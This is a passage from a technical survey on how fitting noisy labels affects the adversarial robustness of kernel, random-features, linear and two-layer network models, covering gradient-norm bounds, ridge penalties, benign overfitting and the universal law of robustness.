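up to terms that vanish in the limit, where σ_y is the standard deviation of the labels and v = h(1) − h(0) − h′(0) is the extra diagonal term in El Karoui's approximation. For the ReLU kernel with n = d/4, this gives 0.19·σ_y√n. The argument uses only the size of the labels, so it applies equally to labels without any noise.

### How steep the interpolator is

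Dohmatob also proves an upper bound of order √n for the minimum-norm interpolator with ReLU random features of infinite width and n below d. The squared norm of this interpolator is yᵀK⁻¹y, which is at most ‖y‖²/λ_min(K). The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which played no part in the lower bound, is needed here. By El Karoui's approximation it is at least about v + h′(0)(1 − √(n/d))², or 0.31 when n = d/4. For the ReLU kernel, the Lipschitz constant of a function is at most its norm, since

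|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖·√(2 − 2h(⟨x, x′⟩)) ≤ ‖f‖·‖x − x′‖.

So S is at most 1.81·σ_y√n in this example. Dohmatob writes both bounds with the factor τ², but his proof of the upper bound gives τ√n. S must be proportional to τ when the labels are pure noise, because doubling every label doubles the gradient of an interpolator. The difference between τ and τ² doesn't matter at a fixed noise level.

For pure-noise labels one can calculate the value between these bounds. With ρ = v/h′(0) and λᵢ for the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, the nearly linear form of the kernel gives

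S² ≈ τ²·Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + ρ)².

At n = d/4, the formula gives S ≈ 0.74·τ√n for the ReLU kernel (ρ = 0.36) and S ≈ 1.15·τ√n for a purely linear kernel (ρ = 0).

The diagonal term reduces the steepness because its share of the fit, v·c, exists only at the training points and hardly changes the gradient at a new input. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) splits the kernel in the same way to analyze kernel gradient flow. In that analysis, the linear part learns the rule shared by the samples, and the diagonal part adds the capacity to fit unpredictable labels.

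How steep memorization makes the model therefore depends on the kernel, even when the order √n does not. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/s²) with s = 0.5 satisfies every condition of the theorem, but ρ is about 370 and S is only about 0.003·τ√n, or 0.27τ with 10,000 samples in an even higher dimension. This interpolator is close to the cones, with a narrow bump at each training input and values near zero in between.

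### Finite width

For random features of finite width, Dohmatob obtains the same lower bound of order √n when N is proportional to d. Here the output weights a control the norm of the function, so the proof uses the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix instead of the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. This smallest eigenvalue stays positive for activations such as the ReLU, even when n exceeds d. He expects the finite-width and infinite-width cases to agree, since a model with fewer neurons has less freedom to be smooth.

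With ReLU features, the gradient energy has a simple form. The derivative of the ReLU is 0 or 1. Two different neurons are both active on about a quarter of the inputs, because their weight vectors are almost orthogonal, and a single neuron is active on half. Averaging the squared gradient over inputs then gives

S(f)² ≈ ¼·(‖Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ‖² + ‖a‖²).

S is thus at least half the norm of the output weights, ‖a‖, and when N is proportional to d, it is at most a constant times ‖a‖. Mei and Montanari had already derived the limit of ‖a‖, and Dohmatob uses the version of their result for labels that are pure noise. He shows that in the proportional limit S is of order √n at every fixed ridge λ, except when λ = 0 and N = n, where S/√n diverges.

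The bound for the finite-width NTK is much lower. If N is proportional to d and n is at least of order N, a memorizing function has S at least of order √(n/N). This matches the rate that Bubeck and co-authors conjectured for the Lipschitz constant of any memorizing two-layer network. The NTK model has Nd features, which are the entries of σ′(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)x divided by √N. The smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is of order 1/N.

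This eigenvalue estimate is the least secure step in the proof. It treats σ′(⟨wⱼ, x⟩) and x as independent, which is correct on average over random weights but not for one fixed draw. For example, with the activation z², every feature is a quadratic function of x. Such functions span at most d(d + 1)/2 dimensions, so the covariance matrix has a zero eigenvalue once N exceeds (d + 1)/2. The proof's formula still gives a positive value as long as N is below d.

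Dohmatob describes all the lower bounds as tight in the paper's abstract, but proves upper bounds only for linear models and random features. Bombari and colleagues later proved an upper bound for the NTK with even activations, whose kernels have h′(0) = 0. With a ReLU activation and n below d, the infinite-width NTK has a stronger lower bound of order √n. A wide finite network should approach that behavior, so √(n/N) probably underestimates its steepness.

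### Experiments and multiple descent

Dohmatob tested these predictions on the linear example, with τ between 0 and 1, and estimated S from the gradients at 500 fresh inputs. He used three settings:

| Model | d | N | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features and NTK, infinite width | 500 | ∞ | 100 to 1,000 |
| Random features, finite width | 300 | 100 to 1,000 | 200 to 1,000 |
| NTK, finite width | 50 | 40 | 20 to 3,020 |

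With the ReLU, S rose at least linearly with (R⋆ − R̂)√n in the first two settings and with (R⋆ − R̂)√(n/N) in the third. The infinite-width runs continued past n = d, where the theorem no longer applies. The NTK runs used a single finite width, so they support the √n growth but cannot test the division by √N.

With the absolute-value activation, by contrast, the curve was flat at infinite width, so adding noisy samples did not make the interpolator steeper. The random features kernel for this activation is 2/π + t²/π plus higher-order terms. It has no linear term, so h′(0) = 0 and the theorem does not apply. The kernel instead fits the noise through its diagonal part.

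The experiments also showed multiple descent in robustness, with S rising to a peak and falling again more than once as n grows at a fixed width. The test error follows the same pattern. For the NTK model, S peaked with every activation at n = Nd = 2,000, where the number of samples equals the number of trained parameters. Dohmatob reports another peak at n = N = 40 with the tanh and the Gaussian error function, but his sample sizes were 100 apart, which is too coarse to distinguish this location from n = d = 50.

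For random features with d = 300 and N = 600, the peaks were at n = d and n = N. Dohmatob attributes the peaks to badly conditioned kernel matrices. His theorem explains the one at n = N, where the output weights of the ridgeless model diverge, and he leaves the others to future work. He says the peak at n = N is visible only with the tanh and error function activations, which is hard to reconcile with a theorem that also covers the ReLU and the absolute value.

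More label noise made the peaks higher. Adding a ridge penalty lowered S and removed the peaks. Dohmatob therefore warns against unpenalized interpolation with very wide networks when d exceeds n, and recommends choosing the penalty to balance fit against robustness.

These plots vary n, but the theorem also covers varying the width N at fixed n and d. The ridgeless model is steepest at N = n. Beyond that, the norm of the output weights falls toward a positive constant times √n, so extra width removes the peak but not all of the steepness caused by fitting the noise.

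### What √n shows when the signal is strong

In the noisy runs of the linear example, the labels are almost pure noise. With ‖β‖ = 1 and inputs on the unit sphere, the signal ⟨β, x⟩ has variance 1/d, which is 0.002 at d = 500, while the noise variance is at least 0.04. The zero predictor's test error is therefore at most 5% above the best possible. The true function has S just below 1, and the zero predictor has S = 0. A model that memorizes these labels becomes far steeper than either but can be only slightly more accurate than the zero predictor.

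The comparison changes if the signal has variance 1, because the Poincaré inequality then implies that the true function has S of at least √(d − 1). This is larger than √n when n < d − 1. An S of order √n therefore does not show that the model is steeper than the function it should learn. The shorter proof gives the same order for an interpolator of noiseless labels with variance 1.

Linear regression allows the contributions of signal and noise to be separated. For n below d, the minimum-norm interpolator has the weight vector θ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Dohmatob expands ‖θ‖² into a signal term, a noise term and a cross term, and the cross term averages to zero. Averaging the other two gives, in high dimension,

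‖θ‖² ≈ (n/d)‖β‖² + τ²n/(1 − n/d).

The first term comes from the part of β in the span of the n training inputs. The second comes from fitting the noise, and it diverges as n approaches d because XXᵀ becomes nearly singular. The table gives the formula's values for a signal of variance 1 (‖β‖² = d) and τ² = 0.5. All entries are divided by d, so the total for the true function is 1. The last column includes only the part of θ orthogonal to β, which determines the effect of attacks that leave the true answer unchanged. It is 0 for the true function.

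| n/d | From the signal | From the noise | Total | Orthogonal to β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 4.50 | 5.40 | 4.59 |

At n = d/2, the interpolator fits all the label noise but has the same gradient energy as the true function. With fewer samples, it is less steep than the true function because it has learned only a small part of the signal. Memorization makes it much steeper only as n approaches d.

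The last column shows damage that isn't visible in the total. At n = d/2, three quarters of the interpolator's gradient energy lies in directions that don't affect the correct answer. Label noise accounts for two thirds of that energy, and the remaining third would be present even with noiseless labels.

The lower bound in Dohmatob's theorem does not capture the sharp rise in steepness near n = d. Its constant contains the factor 1 − √(n/d), which falls to zero as n approaches d, while the steepness that a linear interpolator gains from fitting noise grows without limit. The factor appears because the proof allows for coefficients that lie along the direction in which C is smallest.

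The separation of signal and noise extends beyond linear regression. In kernel ridge regression and random features models, the gradient at a test point is linear in the training labels, so ∇f(x) = A(x)y for a matrix A(x) that does not depend on them. If y = g + ξ, where g holds the values of the true function and ξ is independent noise, the average of ‖∇f(x)‖² over the noise is

‖A(x)g‖² + τ²‖A(x)‖_F²,

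where ‖A‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of A. Noise therefore always adds to the average gradient energy, however strong the signal. Bombari and colleagues prove a high-probability version for random features models that interpolate and are much wider than n and d. The sensitivity at x is at least (τ/2)·‖x‖·‖A(x)‖_F, for any true function. The probability is high if no single direction dominates A(x).

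This result isolates the effect of the fitted noise without comparing the model with the true function. Dohmatob and Bietti make that comparison in their later work, where they divide the model's gradient energy by the target's. The totals in the table are this ratio for linear regression.

The √n scaling of the gradient also depends on the length of the inputs. For inputs of length √d, the gradient of a model that memorizes noise is of order τ√(n/d) rather than τ√n. An attack of fixed radius ε then changes the output by about ετ√(n/d), which stays bounded in the proportional limit. If the radius is instead a fixed fraction η of the input's length, the change is about ητ√n, which grows with the dataset.

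## Interpolation and ridge: when an imperfect fit is safer

Fitting label noise makes a model steeper, and a ridge penalty limits how much noise the model can fit. In linear regression, we can calculate exactly how much robustness the penalty recovers, and whether an exact fit reduces robustness when the labels contain no noise.

### A worked example

Take standard Gaussian inputs with d = 2n, a target with ‖β‖ = 1 and noise variance τ² = 0.5. Ribeiro and Schön quote the limits for the minimum-norm interpolator when d exceeds n:

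M² = τ² + (1 − n/d) + τ²/(d/n − 1) and ‖θ‖² = n/d + τ²/(d/n − 1).

The second formula is the earlier split of the norm into signal and noise, for inputs of length √d. In the first formula, 1 − n/d is the share of the signal that the interpolator misses. Every term equals 0.5 here, so the squared norm is 1 and the ordinary risk is 1.5, the same as the zero predictor's. The interpolator has learned half of the signal, but the noise it fitted adds as much error as the learned signal removes.

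Ridge regression minimizes Σᵢ(yᵢ − ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩)² + λ‖θ‖². Write μ = λ/n and γ = d/n, and let s stand for an eigenvalue of XᵀX/n. Along the corresponding eigenvector, the penalty keeps a fraction s/(s + μ) of the signal and loses the fraction μ/(s + μ). Let m be the average of 1/(s + μ) over all d eigenvalues and m₂ the average of 1/(s + μ)². Adding the squared lost signal to the fitted noise gives

‖θ − β‖² = μ²m₂ + γτ²(m − μm₂).

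Similarly, ⟨θ, β⟩ = 1 − μm, and therefore ‖θ‖² = ‖θ − β‖² + 1 − 2μm. Marčenko and Pastur's law supplies the limit of m,

m = [√((1 − γ + μ)² + 4γμ) − (1 − γ + μ)] / (2γμ),

and m₂ is minus its derivative in μ. Donhauser and colleagues build their exact risk for ridge regression on the same function.

The ordinary risk is lowest at μ = γτ², where ‖θ − β‖² simplifies to μm and ‖θ‖² to 1 − μm. In the example μ = 1 and m = 1/√2, so the ordinary risk is 0.5 + 0.707 ≈ 1.21 and the squared norm is about 0.29. The closed form for Gaussian data, M² + ε²‖θ‖² + 2√(2/π)·ε·M‖θ‖, then gives the adversarial risks at ε = 0.2:

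- interpolator: 1.5 + 0.04 + 0.391 ≈ 1.93
- ridge: 1.207 + 0.012 + 0.190 ≈ 1.41

The table adds some comparisons. Its second row is a kernel model, explained below.

| Model | Fits every label | Ordinary risk | ‖θ‖² | Adversarial risk, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm linear interpolator | yes | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| ReLU kernel interpolator, linearized | yes | 1.21 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
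| Ridge, λ = n (best ordinary risk) | no | 1.21 | 0.29 | 1.41 |
| Ridge, λ = 2.5n (best adversarial risk) | no | 1.24 | 0.13 | 1.38 |
| Zero predictor | no | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| True function | no | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The linear interpolator is worse than the zero predictor at every positive attack radius, while the ridge model with λ = n stays better up to a radius of about 0.28. At ε = 0.2, a little over half of the ridge model's advantage over the interpolator comes from better accuracy on clean data, and the rest comes from a smaller response to the attack. Tuning the penalty for the attack gains only another 0.03, so a penalty chosen on clean data already provides most of the benefit at this radius.

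This ranking is the same when the attacker may use only directions orthogonal to β, so it does not come from holding the label fixed while the attacker moves along β. Under this restriction, the adversarial risk is 1.87 for the interpolator, 1.37 for the ridge model with λ = n and still 1.50 for the zero predictor.

### From linear to kernel ridge regression

Kernel linearization carries these figures over to inner-product kernels. In the proportional limit, kernel ridge regression with penalty λ acts on fresh inputs like linear ridge regression with penalty

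d(λ + v)/h′(0),

where v is the extra ridge that comes from the kernel's nonlinear part. For ReLU random features of infinite width, the penalty is 0.36d even at λ = 0, or 0.73n in the example. This model fits every noisy label exactly and still has an adversarial risk of about 1.44, close to that of the tuned ridge model. With the kernel scaled so that h(1) = 1, an explicit penalty of only λ ≈ 0.07 brings it to 1.41. An exact fit is therefore not harmful in itself in this setting. The damage depends on how much of the noise the linear part of the kernel has to fit.

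The reduction needs n proportional to d, nearly orthogonal inputs with equal variance in every direction, a smooth kernel with h′(0) > 0, and labels that average zero. It also needs a fixed attack radius for inputs of length √d, so that the attacker cannot reach the neighborhood of a training input. El Karoui's theorem covers only the kernel matrix on the training data. At an attacked input, a further Taylor expansion suggests that the nonlinear terms vanish for all perturbations within the radius, but this argument is heuristic. The kernel row of the table is therefore a prediction from the linear model, not a proven result.

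A rigorous alternative is to bound the risk from above. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker perturb the kernel's feature vector φ(x) instead of the input x. If the perturbation has norm at most ρ in the feature space, the worst loss is exactly

(|y − f(x)| + ρ‖f‖)².

If ρ is at least the distance that an input attack moves the feature vector, this loss is an upper bound on the loss under that attack. For the ReLU kernel, an input attack of size ε moves the feature vector by at most ε/√d when inputs have length √d. The interpolator in the example has ‖f‖ ≈ 1.50√n, and the bound on its adversarial risk is 1.63, compared with 1.44 from linearization. The bound is too loose to show that this model beats the zero predictor.

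### Exact fits to noiseless labels

Without label noise, the usual reason for a ridge disappears. Earlier work on ordinary test error had concluded that strongly overparameterized models need little or no penalty, and some of it found the best penalty to be zero or even negative. Donhauser and colleagues show that robust error behaves differently. They use Gaussian inputs, noiseless linear labels and consistent attacks, which move only in directions orthogonal to β. In this setting the robust risk tends to

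R + ε²P + 2√(2/π)·ε·√(PR),

where R = ‖θ − β‖² is the ordinary error and P = ‖θ⊥‖² is the squared length of the part of θ orthogonal to β. Their simulations with n = 1,000 lie close to this formula. Evaluating it at their radius of 0.4 gives the following values.

| d/n | Interpolator, ordinary error | Interpolator, robust risk | Best ridge, robust risk | Zero predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
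| 4 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.09 | just under 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gain is small, about 3% to 8%. Both the gain and the best penalty grow with d/n. At d/n = 8, the best ridge model is almost the zero predictor, so most of its advantage comes from shrinking its predictions toward zero.

For every ε > 0, a small enough penalty μ lowers the robust risk. Along each direction that the data cover, the penalty removes a fraction of about μ/s of the signal. The ordinary error depends on the square of this fraction, so it rises by an amount proportional to μ². The length of θ shrinks by an amount proportional to μ, and P falls with it, which outweighs the rise in ordinary error when μ is small. At ε = 0 only the ordinary error counts, so the best penalty is zero. Donhauser and colleagues describe the same trade-off as a fall in the orthogonal error that outweighs the rise in the error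 along β.

They compare ridge with ordinary least squares rather than with adversarial training because, they argue, the adversarial training loss in linear regression can never reach zero. But Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) prove in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* that for small enough perturbations, adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator, so a model can minimize that loss and still fit all the unperturbed labels.

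Donhauser and colleagues find the same effect in logistic regression with labels sign⟨β, x⟩, where β has a single nonzero coordinate. The attacker may change each coordinate of x by up to ε. They train the classifier on worst-case perturbed inputs, which it can still label perfectly in high dimensions. At d/n = 8 and ε = 0.1, robust training accuracy reaches 100% once the ridge is small enough, and reducing the ridge well below that level raises both the ordinary and the robust test error. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar benefit to using a ridge.

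At this radius, perturbing the training inputs can push about 8% of them across the true decision boundary, which makes their labels wrong. To rule out wrong labels as the cause of the interpolating classifier's lower robustness, Donhauser and colleagues also trained with perturbations orthogonal to β, which never make a label wrong. The interpolating classifier was still less robust than the regularized one.

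The explanation for classification differs from the one for regression and is a conjecture supported by simulations. Without a penalty, training approaches the classifier with the largest minimum margin, where an example's margin measures how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary. Because the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, raising the smallest margin means giving some weight to every example, which spreads θ over many coordinates. A strong penalty instead favors a large average margin and a sparser θ, which is closer to the true β and less affected by coordinatewise attacks.

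Consistent with this account, flipping a moderate share of the training labels lowered the robust error of the unpenalized classifier when d = 8,000 and n = 1,000. The wrong labels made a perfect robust fit impossible and so kept training away from the maximum-margin solution. Donhauser and colleagues do not recommend flipping labels as a defense, because a well-chosen ridge penalty worked better at every noise level they tried.

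They also trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 images of the digits 1 and 3. They first removed images with doubtful labels by discarding any that took at least one of three networks more than 100 epochs to fit. Even without those images, networks stopped early had higher robust accuracy than networks trained to convergence. The theory does not cover this experiment, because the proofs rely on the closed-form attack for linear models.

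### Adding features to a linear interpolator

When d, and with it the number of parameters, grows while n and ‖β‖ stay fixed, the formula for ‖θ‖² implies that the linear interpolator's norm ‖θ‖ falls roughly like √(n/d). Ribeiro and Schön conclude that extra features can make the interpolator more robust to Euclidean attacks. In their simulation with n = 300, ‖β‖² = 2 and τ² = 1, the ordinary risk eventually rises as d grows, while the adversarial risk at ε = 2 keeps falling.

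In this isotropic setting, however, the interpolator becomes more robust as d/n grows because it captures less of the signal. In the worked example at ε = 0.2, its adversarial risk falls from 1.93 at d/n = 2 to 1.68 at d/n = 4 and 1.59 at d/n = 20. It approaches 1.5, the risk of the zero predictor, from above.

Ribeiro and Schön therefore add a model in which more features also carry more information. The label depends on 20 hidden variables, and each feature is a noisy measurement of them. With n = 200, adding features lowers both the ordinary risk and the Euclidean adversarial risk, and both end up lower than in the underparameterized range.

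Coordinatewise attacks reverse this conclusion in some cases, because their effect depends on the sum of absolute weights, ‖θ‖₁. Simulations suggest, and Ribeiro and Schön conjecture, that for the isotropic interpolator the part of ‖θ‖₁ due to the signal is about 0.8√n‖β‖, however many features there are. The constant is close to √(2/π), the value expected if the coordinates of θ were roughly Gaussian. Extra features thus reduce the Euclidean norm of θ but leave ‖θ‖₁ roughly unchanged.

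The effect on the risk then depends on how the inputs scale. In the model with hidden variables, Ribeiro and Schön compare two choices:

- **Euclidean length of the inputs held fixed.** The weights must grow by a factor of √d, and the risk under coordinatewise attacks of fixed size grows linearly with d.
- **Typical largest coordinate held fixed.** The risk under the same attacks stays almost constant.

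They argue that some well-known examples of fragility in high dimension depend on a mismatch between the norm that fixes the size of the inputs and the norm that limits the attack. A ridge penalty did not solve this problem, because ‖θ‖₁ still grew with d at every penalty strength they tried. Lasso, which penalizes ‖θ‖₁ directly, prevented the growth.

### Benign overfitting under attack

In the isotropic example, fitting the noise also harms ordinary accuracy. In benign overfitting, the model fits noisy labels exactly, but its ordinary test error still approaches the lowest possible value. This requires inputs whose variances are very unequal, with a few strong directions that carry the signal and very many weak ones that absorb the noise.

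*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves that, in this setting, the minimum-norm linear interpolator's excess ordinary risk tends to zero as n grows, but its adversarial risk tends to infinity at any fixed Euclidean radius. The true function remains robust because ‖β‖ is bounded. Adversarial risk here measures the squared distance between the prediction at the attacked input and the true function's value at the original input.

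A simplified calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose there are D weak directions, each with variance T/D, where D is much larger than n. In these directions, the training inputs are almost orthogonal to each other and have squared length T. The interpolator has to fit noise of total squared size nτ², and doing so with the weak directions takes weights of squared norm

nτ²/T.

On a fresh input, these weights add a variance of only (T/D)(nτ²/T) = nτ²/D to the prediction, which vanishes when D is much larger than n. But the attacker can push as far in a weak direction as in a strong one, so the adversarial risk includes the term ε²nτ²/T. This term diverges if τ² is much larger than T/n, which is also the noise condition in Hao and Zhang's theorem.

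For example, take n = 1,000, τ² = 0.5, ten directions of variance 1 and a million directions of variance one millionth, so that T = 1. Fitting the noise raises the ordinary error by less than 0.01. But the squared norm of the weights is about 500, so an attack of size 0.1, about 3% of the length of a typical input, adds at least 5 to the risk. The true function with ‖β‖ = 1 would have a risk of 0.01 under the same attack.

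If the signal lies entirely in the strong directions, a ridge penalty solves most of this problem. With λ = 22, the contribution of the weak directions to the squared norm drops from 500 to below 1, and the signal shrinks by about 2%. Hao and Zhang also prove that, under an extra condition, no value of λ makes both the ordinary and the adversarial risk small. The condition is that neither the variances of the directions nor the weights of β along them fall off too quickly. Some of the signal then lies in weak directions, and a penalty that suppresses the noise there also removes signal. They report that adversarial risk also diverges for two-layer networks in the NTK regime.

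Hao and Zhang attribute the vulnerability to noise alone. With noiseless labels, the interpolator is the projection of β onto the span of the training inputs, so its norm is at most ‖β‖ and its vulnerability is bounded. This is compatible with Donhauser and colleagues' finding, because part of the projection is orthogonal to β, and a ridge can still reduce that part.

Classifiers can avoid the damage under some conditions. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) shows that, under moderate perturbations, adversarially trained linear classifiers on two noisy clusters of points can fit the noisy training labels and still come close to the best possible ordinary and adversarial risk. Such a classifier is trained against attacks and only has to predict a sign, so multiplying θ by a positive constant doesn't change its predictions, whereas in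 regression a large norm of θ directly increases the error.

### Attacks that reach a training input

In the high-dimensional models above, a fresh input lies about √(2d) from every training input in the isotropic case, and a bounded attack can only exploit the model's slope. If d stays fixed while n grows, the training inputs fill the space. An attacker can then move a test point onto a nearby training input with a very noisy label, where an interpolator has to reproduce the noise.

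Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, calculate how much interpolation harms adversarial robustness for every possible interpolator, including those that are not kernel methods. Their inputs lie in the unit cube with a density bounded above and below. The true function has smoothness α, and a larger α allows faster learning. A model interpolates with tolerance t if |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| ≤ t at every training point, so t = 0 means an exact fit.

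Their results concern the minimax risk, which is the worst-case risk over all functions of the given smoothness when one uses the best available method. Without any requirement to interpolate, the minimax adversarial risk is of order

ε^(2·min(1, α)) + n^(−2α/(2α+d)).

The first term is the change in the true function within the attack radius, and the second is the usual error of learning from n samples. Requiring tolerance t adds a third term, the average over test points x of

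E[ max over i with ‖xᵢ − x‖ ≤ ε of (|ξᵢ| − t)₊² ],

where (z)₊ is the larger of z and 0. The lower bound follows from considering a true function that is zero everywhere. At training input xᵢ the model must then output a value of size at least |ξᵢ| − t, and the attacker picks the worst such input within reach. For the matching upper bound, Peng and Yang take an estimator that is optimal without interpolation and change its values only at the training inputs, or in tiny neighborhoods around them. This leaves the ordinary risk at its optimal rate, so all of the extra cost appears under attack.

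The size of the extra term depends on how closely the model has to fit Gaussian noise:

| Tolerance t | Extra adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| At least a large enough multiple of √(log n) | No larger in order than the usual learning error |
| Between a constant and a power of log n below 1/2 | Falls more slowly than any power of n, if ε is at least of order n^(−1/d) |
| At most a constant multiple of τ | Of order nεᵈ while nεᵈ is small; does not vanish once nεᵈ is of order 1; of order log(nεᵈ) once nεᵈ exceeds a multiple of log n |

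The quantity nεᵈ is, up to a constant, the expected number of training inputs within the attacker's reach, so more data can make an interpolator less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. For exact fitting in two dimensions with a Euclidean radius of 0.01, a test point away from the edges has on average 0.3 training inputs within reach when n = 1,000, about 3 when n = 10,000 and about 31 when n = 100,000. The extra risk is at least 0.27τ² at n = 1,000 and 0.96τ² at n = 10,000, and it keeps growing with n because the attacker can choose the largest of many noise terms. The true function is bounded, so predicting zero everywhere eventually does better than interpolating.

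In simulations with one-dimensional inputs and noise variance 0.5, Peng and Yang compared local polynomial regression, which does not interpolate, with a singular-kernel method that does. The singular-kernel method fits every label exactly and still converges at the optimal rate when there is no attack. For one target with 80 samples, the errors without an attack were similar, at 0.072 for local polynomial regression and 0.093 for the interpolator. An attack of radius 0.05 raised them to 0.158 and 0.827. For another target, under an attack of radius 0.1, increasing the number of samples from 80 to 300 lowered the error of local polynomial regression from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised that of the interpolator from 1.233 to 2.246.

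A similar pattern appeared in a neural network trained to predict the fuel consumption of 392 cars. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, training from epoch 30 to epoch 1,000 raised the ordinary test error by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. The adversarial error at a coordinatewise radius of 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. With all seven inputs, the relative increase was smaller.

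Peng and Yang conclude that no change of architecture can make a network that closely fits noisy labels optimally robust. The strength of this conclusion depends on the dimension d, because the extra risk stops vanishing at an attack radius of order n^(−1/d). For n = 50,000, this expression is about 0.004 when d = 2 and 0.996, almost the full width of the cube, for 32 by 32 color images (d = 3,072). At the small radii typical of attacks on images, the theorem therefore predicts extra risk only if the images lie close to a set of much lower dimension, where the training inputs are much closer together.

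## Overparameterization: when more parameters permit a robust fit

In high dimension, a function can fit noisy labels exactly without becoming steep, as the example built from cones shows. But such a function has to store every training input and label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, while n parameters are usually enough for an exact fit. The law of robustness, a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, shows that a model with far fewer than nd parameters cannot fit noise with such a small Lipschitz constant.

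### The conjecture for two-layer networks

In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) proposed the law for networks with N neurons in which both layers are trained. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and each label is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. They conjectured that, for any Lipschitz activation function, with high probability every such network that fits all the labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/N). They also conjectured that, for some activation function, networks can attain this order at every width from about n/d neurons, the fewest that can fit the data, to about n.

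For n = 10,000 and d = 100, ignoring constant factors, 100 neurons can fit the labels with a Lipschitz constant of about 10. Reducing that constant to about 1 takes 10,000 neurons, or one per sample.

The wide end of this range is easy to construct. The ReLU network

f(x) = Σᵢ 10yᵢ·max(⟨xᵢ, x⟩ − 0.9, 0)

is a version of the cones with one neuron per training input, active only on a small cap of the sphere around that input. It fits every label, and its Lipschitz constant on the sphere is 10.

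Bubeck and colleagues proved the lower bound when n is comparable to d. A network with N neurons depends on x only through its projection onto the N-dimensional space spanned by the first-layer weights. Two training inputs with opposite labels are about √2 apart, but their projections are on average at most a constant times √(N/d) apart, even if the weights were trained to separate them. The output must go from −1 to 1 over this shorter distance, which requires a slope of order √(d/N).

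They also trained two-layer ReLU networks on random labels and recorded the largest gradient norm across 1,000 fresh inputs. With n = 10,000 and d between 10 and 5,000, this maximum grew roughly in proportion to √d for networks with 10n/d neurons and stayed roughly constant for networks with n neurons. Both trends agree with the conjecture, although sampling random inputs can miss steep regions around the training inputs.

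### The universal law

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, extended the bound from two-layer networks to almost any model with p parameters. Let the inputs have norm about 1, and let the labels lie between −1 and 1 with noise variance τ². Suppose f has a training error of at most τ² − Δ for some Δ > 0, so that it has fitted part of the noise. Then, with high probability, every such f in the model class satisfies

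Lip(f) ≥ c·(Δ/τ)·√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors, where c > 0 is a constant.

A two-layer network that trains both layers has p ≈ Nd parameters, which recovers the bound √(n/N). A random features model trains only its N output weights, so its bound is √(nd/N). It needs at least nd features for a bounded Lipschitz constant, whereas a fully trained network may need only n neurons.

The theorem assumes that the parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and that the output changes smoothly with them. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the concentration property described earlier for the sphere, which means that a function with Lipschitz constant L is within about L/√d of its mean on almost all inputs.

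The proof begins with a single function f, fixed before the data arrive. Write zᵢ for the noise in label i. Expanding the training error shows that, apart from rare events, f can get Δ below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise:

(1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ)zᵢ ≥ Δ/4.

The mean of f contributes almost nothing to this sum, because the noise averages to about zero. The rest is an average of n independent terms (f(xᵢ) − E[f])zᵢ, each of size at most about L/√d by isoperimetry. The average therefore has typical size at most L/√(nd) and reaches Δ/4 with probability at most about exp(−c·ndΔ²/L²).

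The second half of the proof covers the model class with a finite list of functions, so that every model is close to one on the list. With p bounded parameters, about e^p functions are enough, ignoring a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The probability that any of them fits the noise is at most the number of functions times the probability for one, or exp(p − c·ndΔ²/L²). This bound is tiny unless p is at least of order ndΔ²/L². Solving for L gives the law except for the factor 1/τ, which requires a finer estimate. A function with small L is nearly constant, so it can match the noise only by chance, and the number of parameters limits how many functions the learner can try.

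No better bound of this generality is possible. For p between n and nd, up to logarithms, Bubeck and Sellke project the inputs onto p/n dimensions and place a smooth bump on each projected input. The projections are about √(p/(nd)) apart, so the bumps do not overlap if their slopes are of order √(nd/p). The resulting function has about p parameters and attains the bound.

The law is only a necessary condition for robustness. With nd parameters a robust fit may exist, but training need not find it, and some model classes may not contain one. The law also applies only to models that fit noise, so, as Bubeck and Sellke point out, stopping training when the error reaches the noise level avoids it, much as a ridge penalty would. Compressing a large network into a small one does not avoid the law, because the same bound holds for a model with s nonzero parameters out of p, with s in place of p,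 apart from a factor of log p.

Bubeck and Sellke tentatively compared the law with published experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. In those experiments, networks trained against attacks became robust at somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. If the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, nd is between about 1 and 10 million. They call this comparison highly speculative, and the proven constants are far too small to support it. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives explicit but unoptimized constants. With 60,000 samples in 784 dimensions and inputs as concentrated as Gaussian ones, its lower bound exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than 50 parameters. The law describes how the required size scales with n and d, but it cannot show that a particular network is too small.

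### Later versions of the law

The law requires some limit on the size of the weights in general, since Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate it. The original conjecture for two-layer networks had no such limit. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for the ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation.

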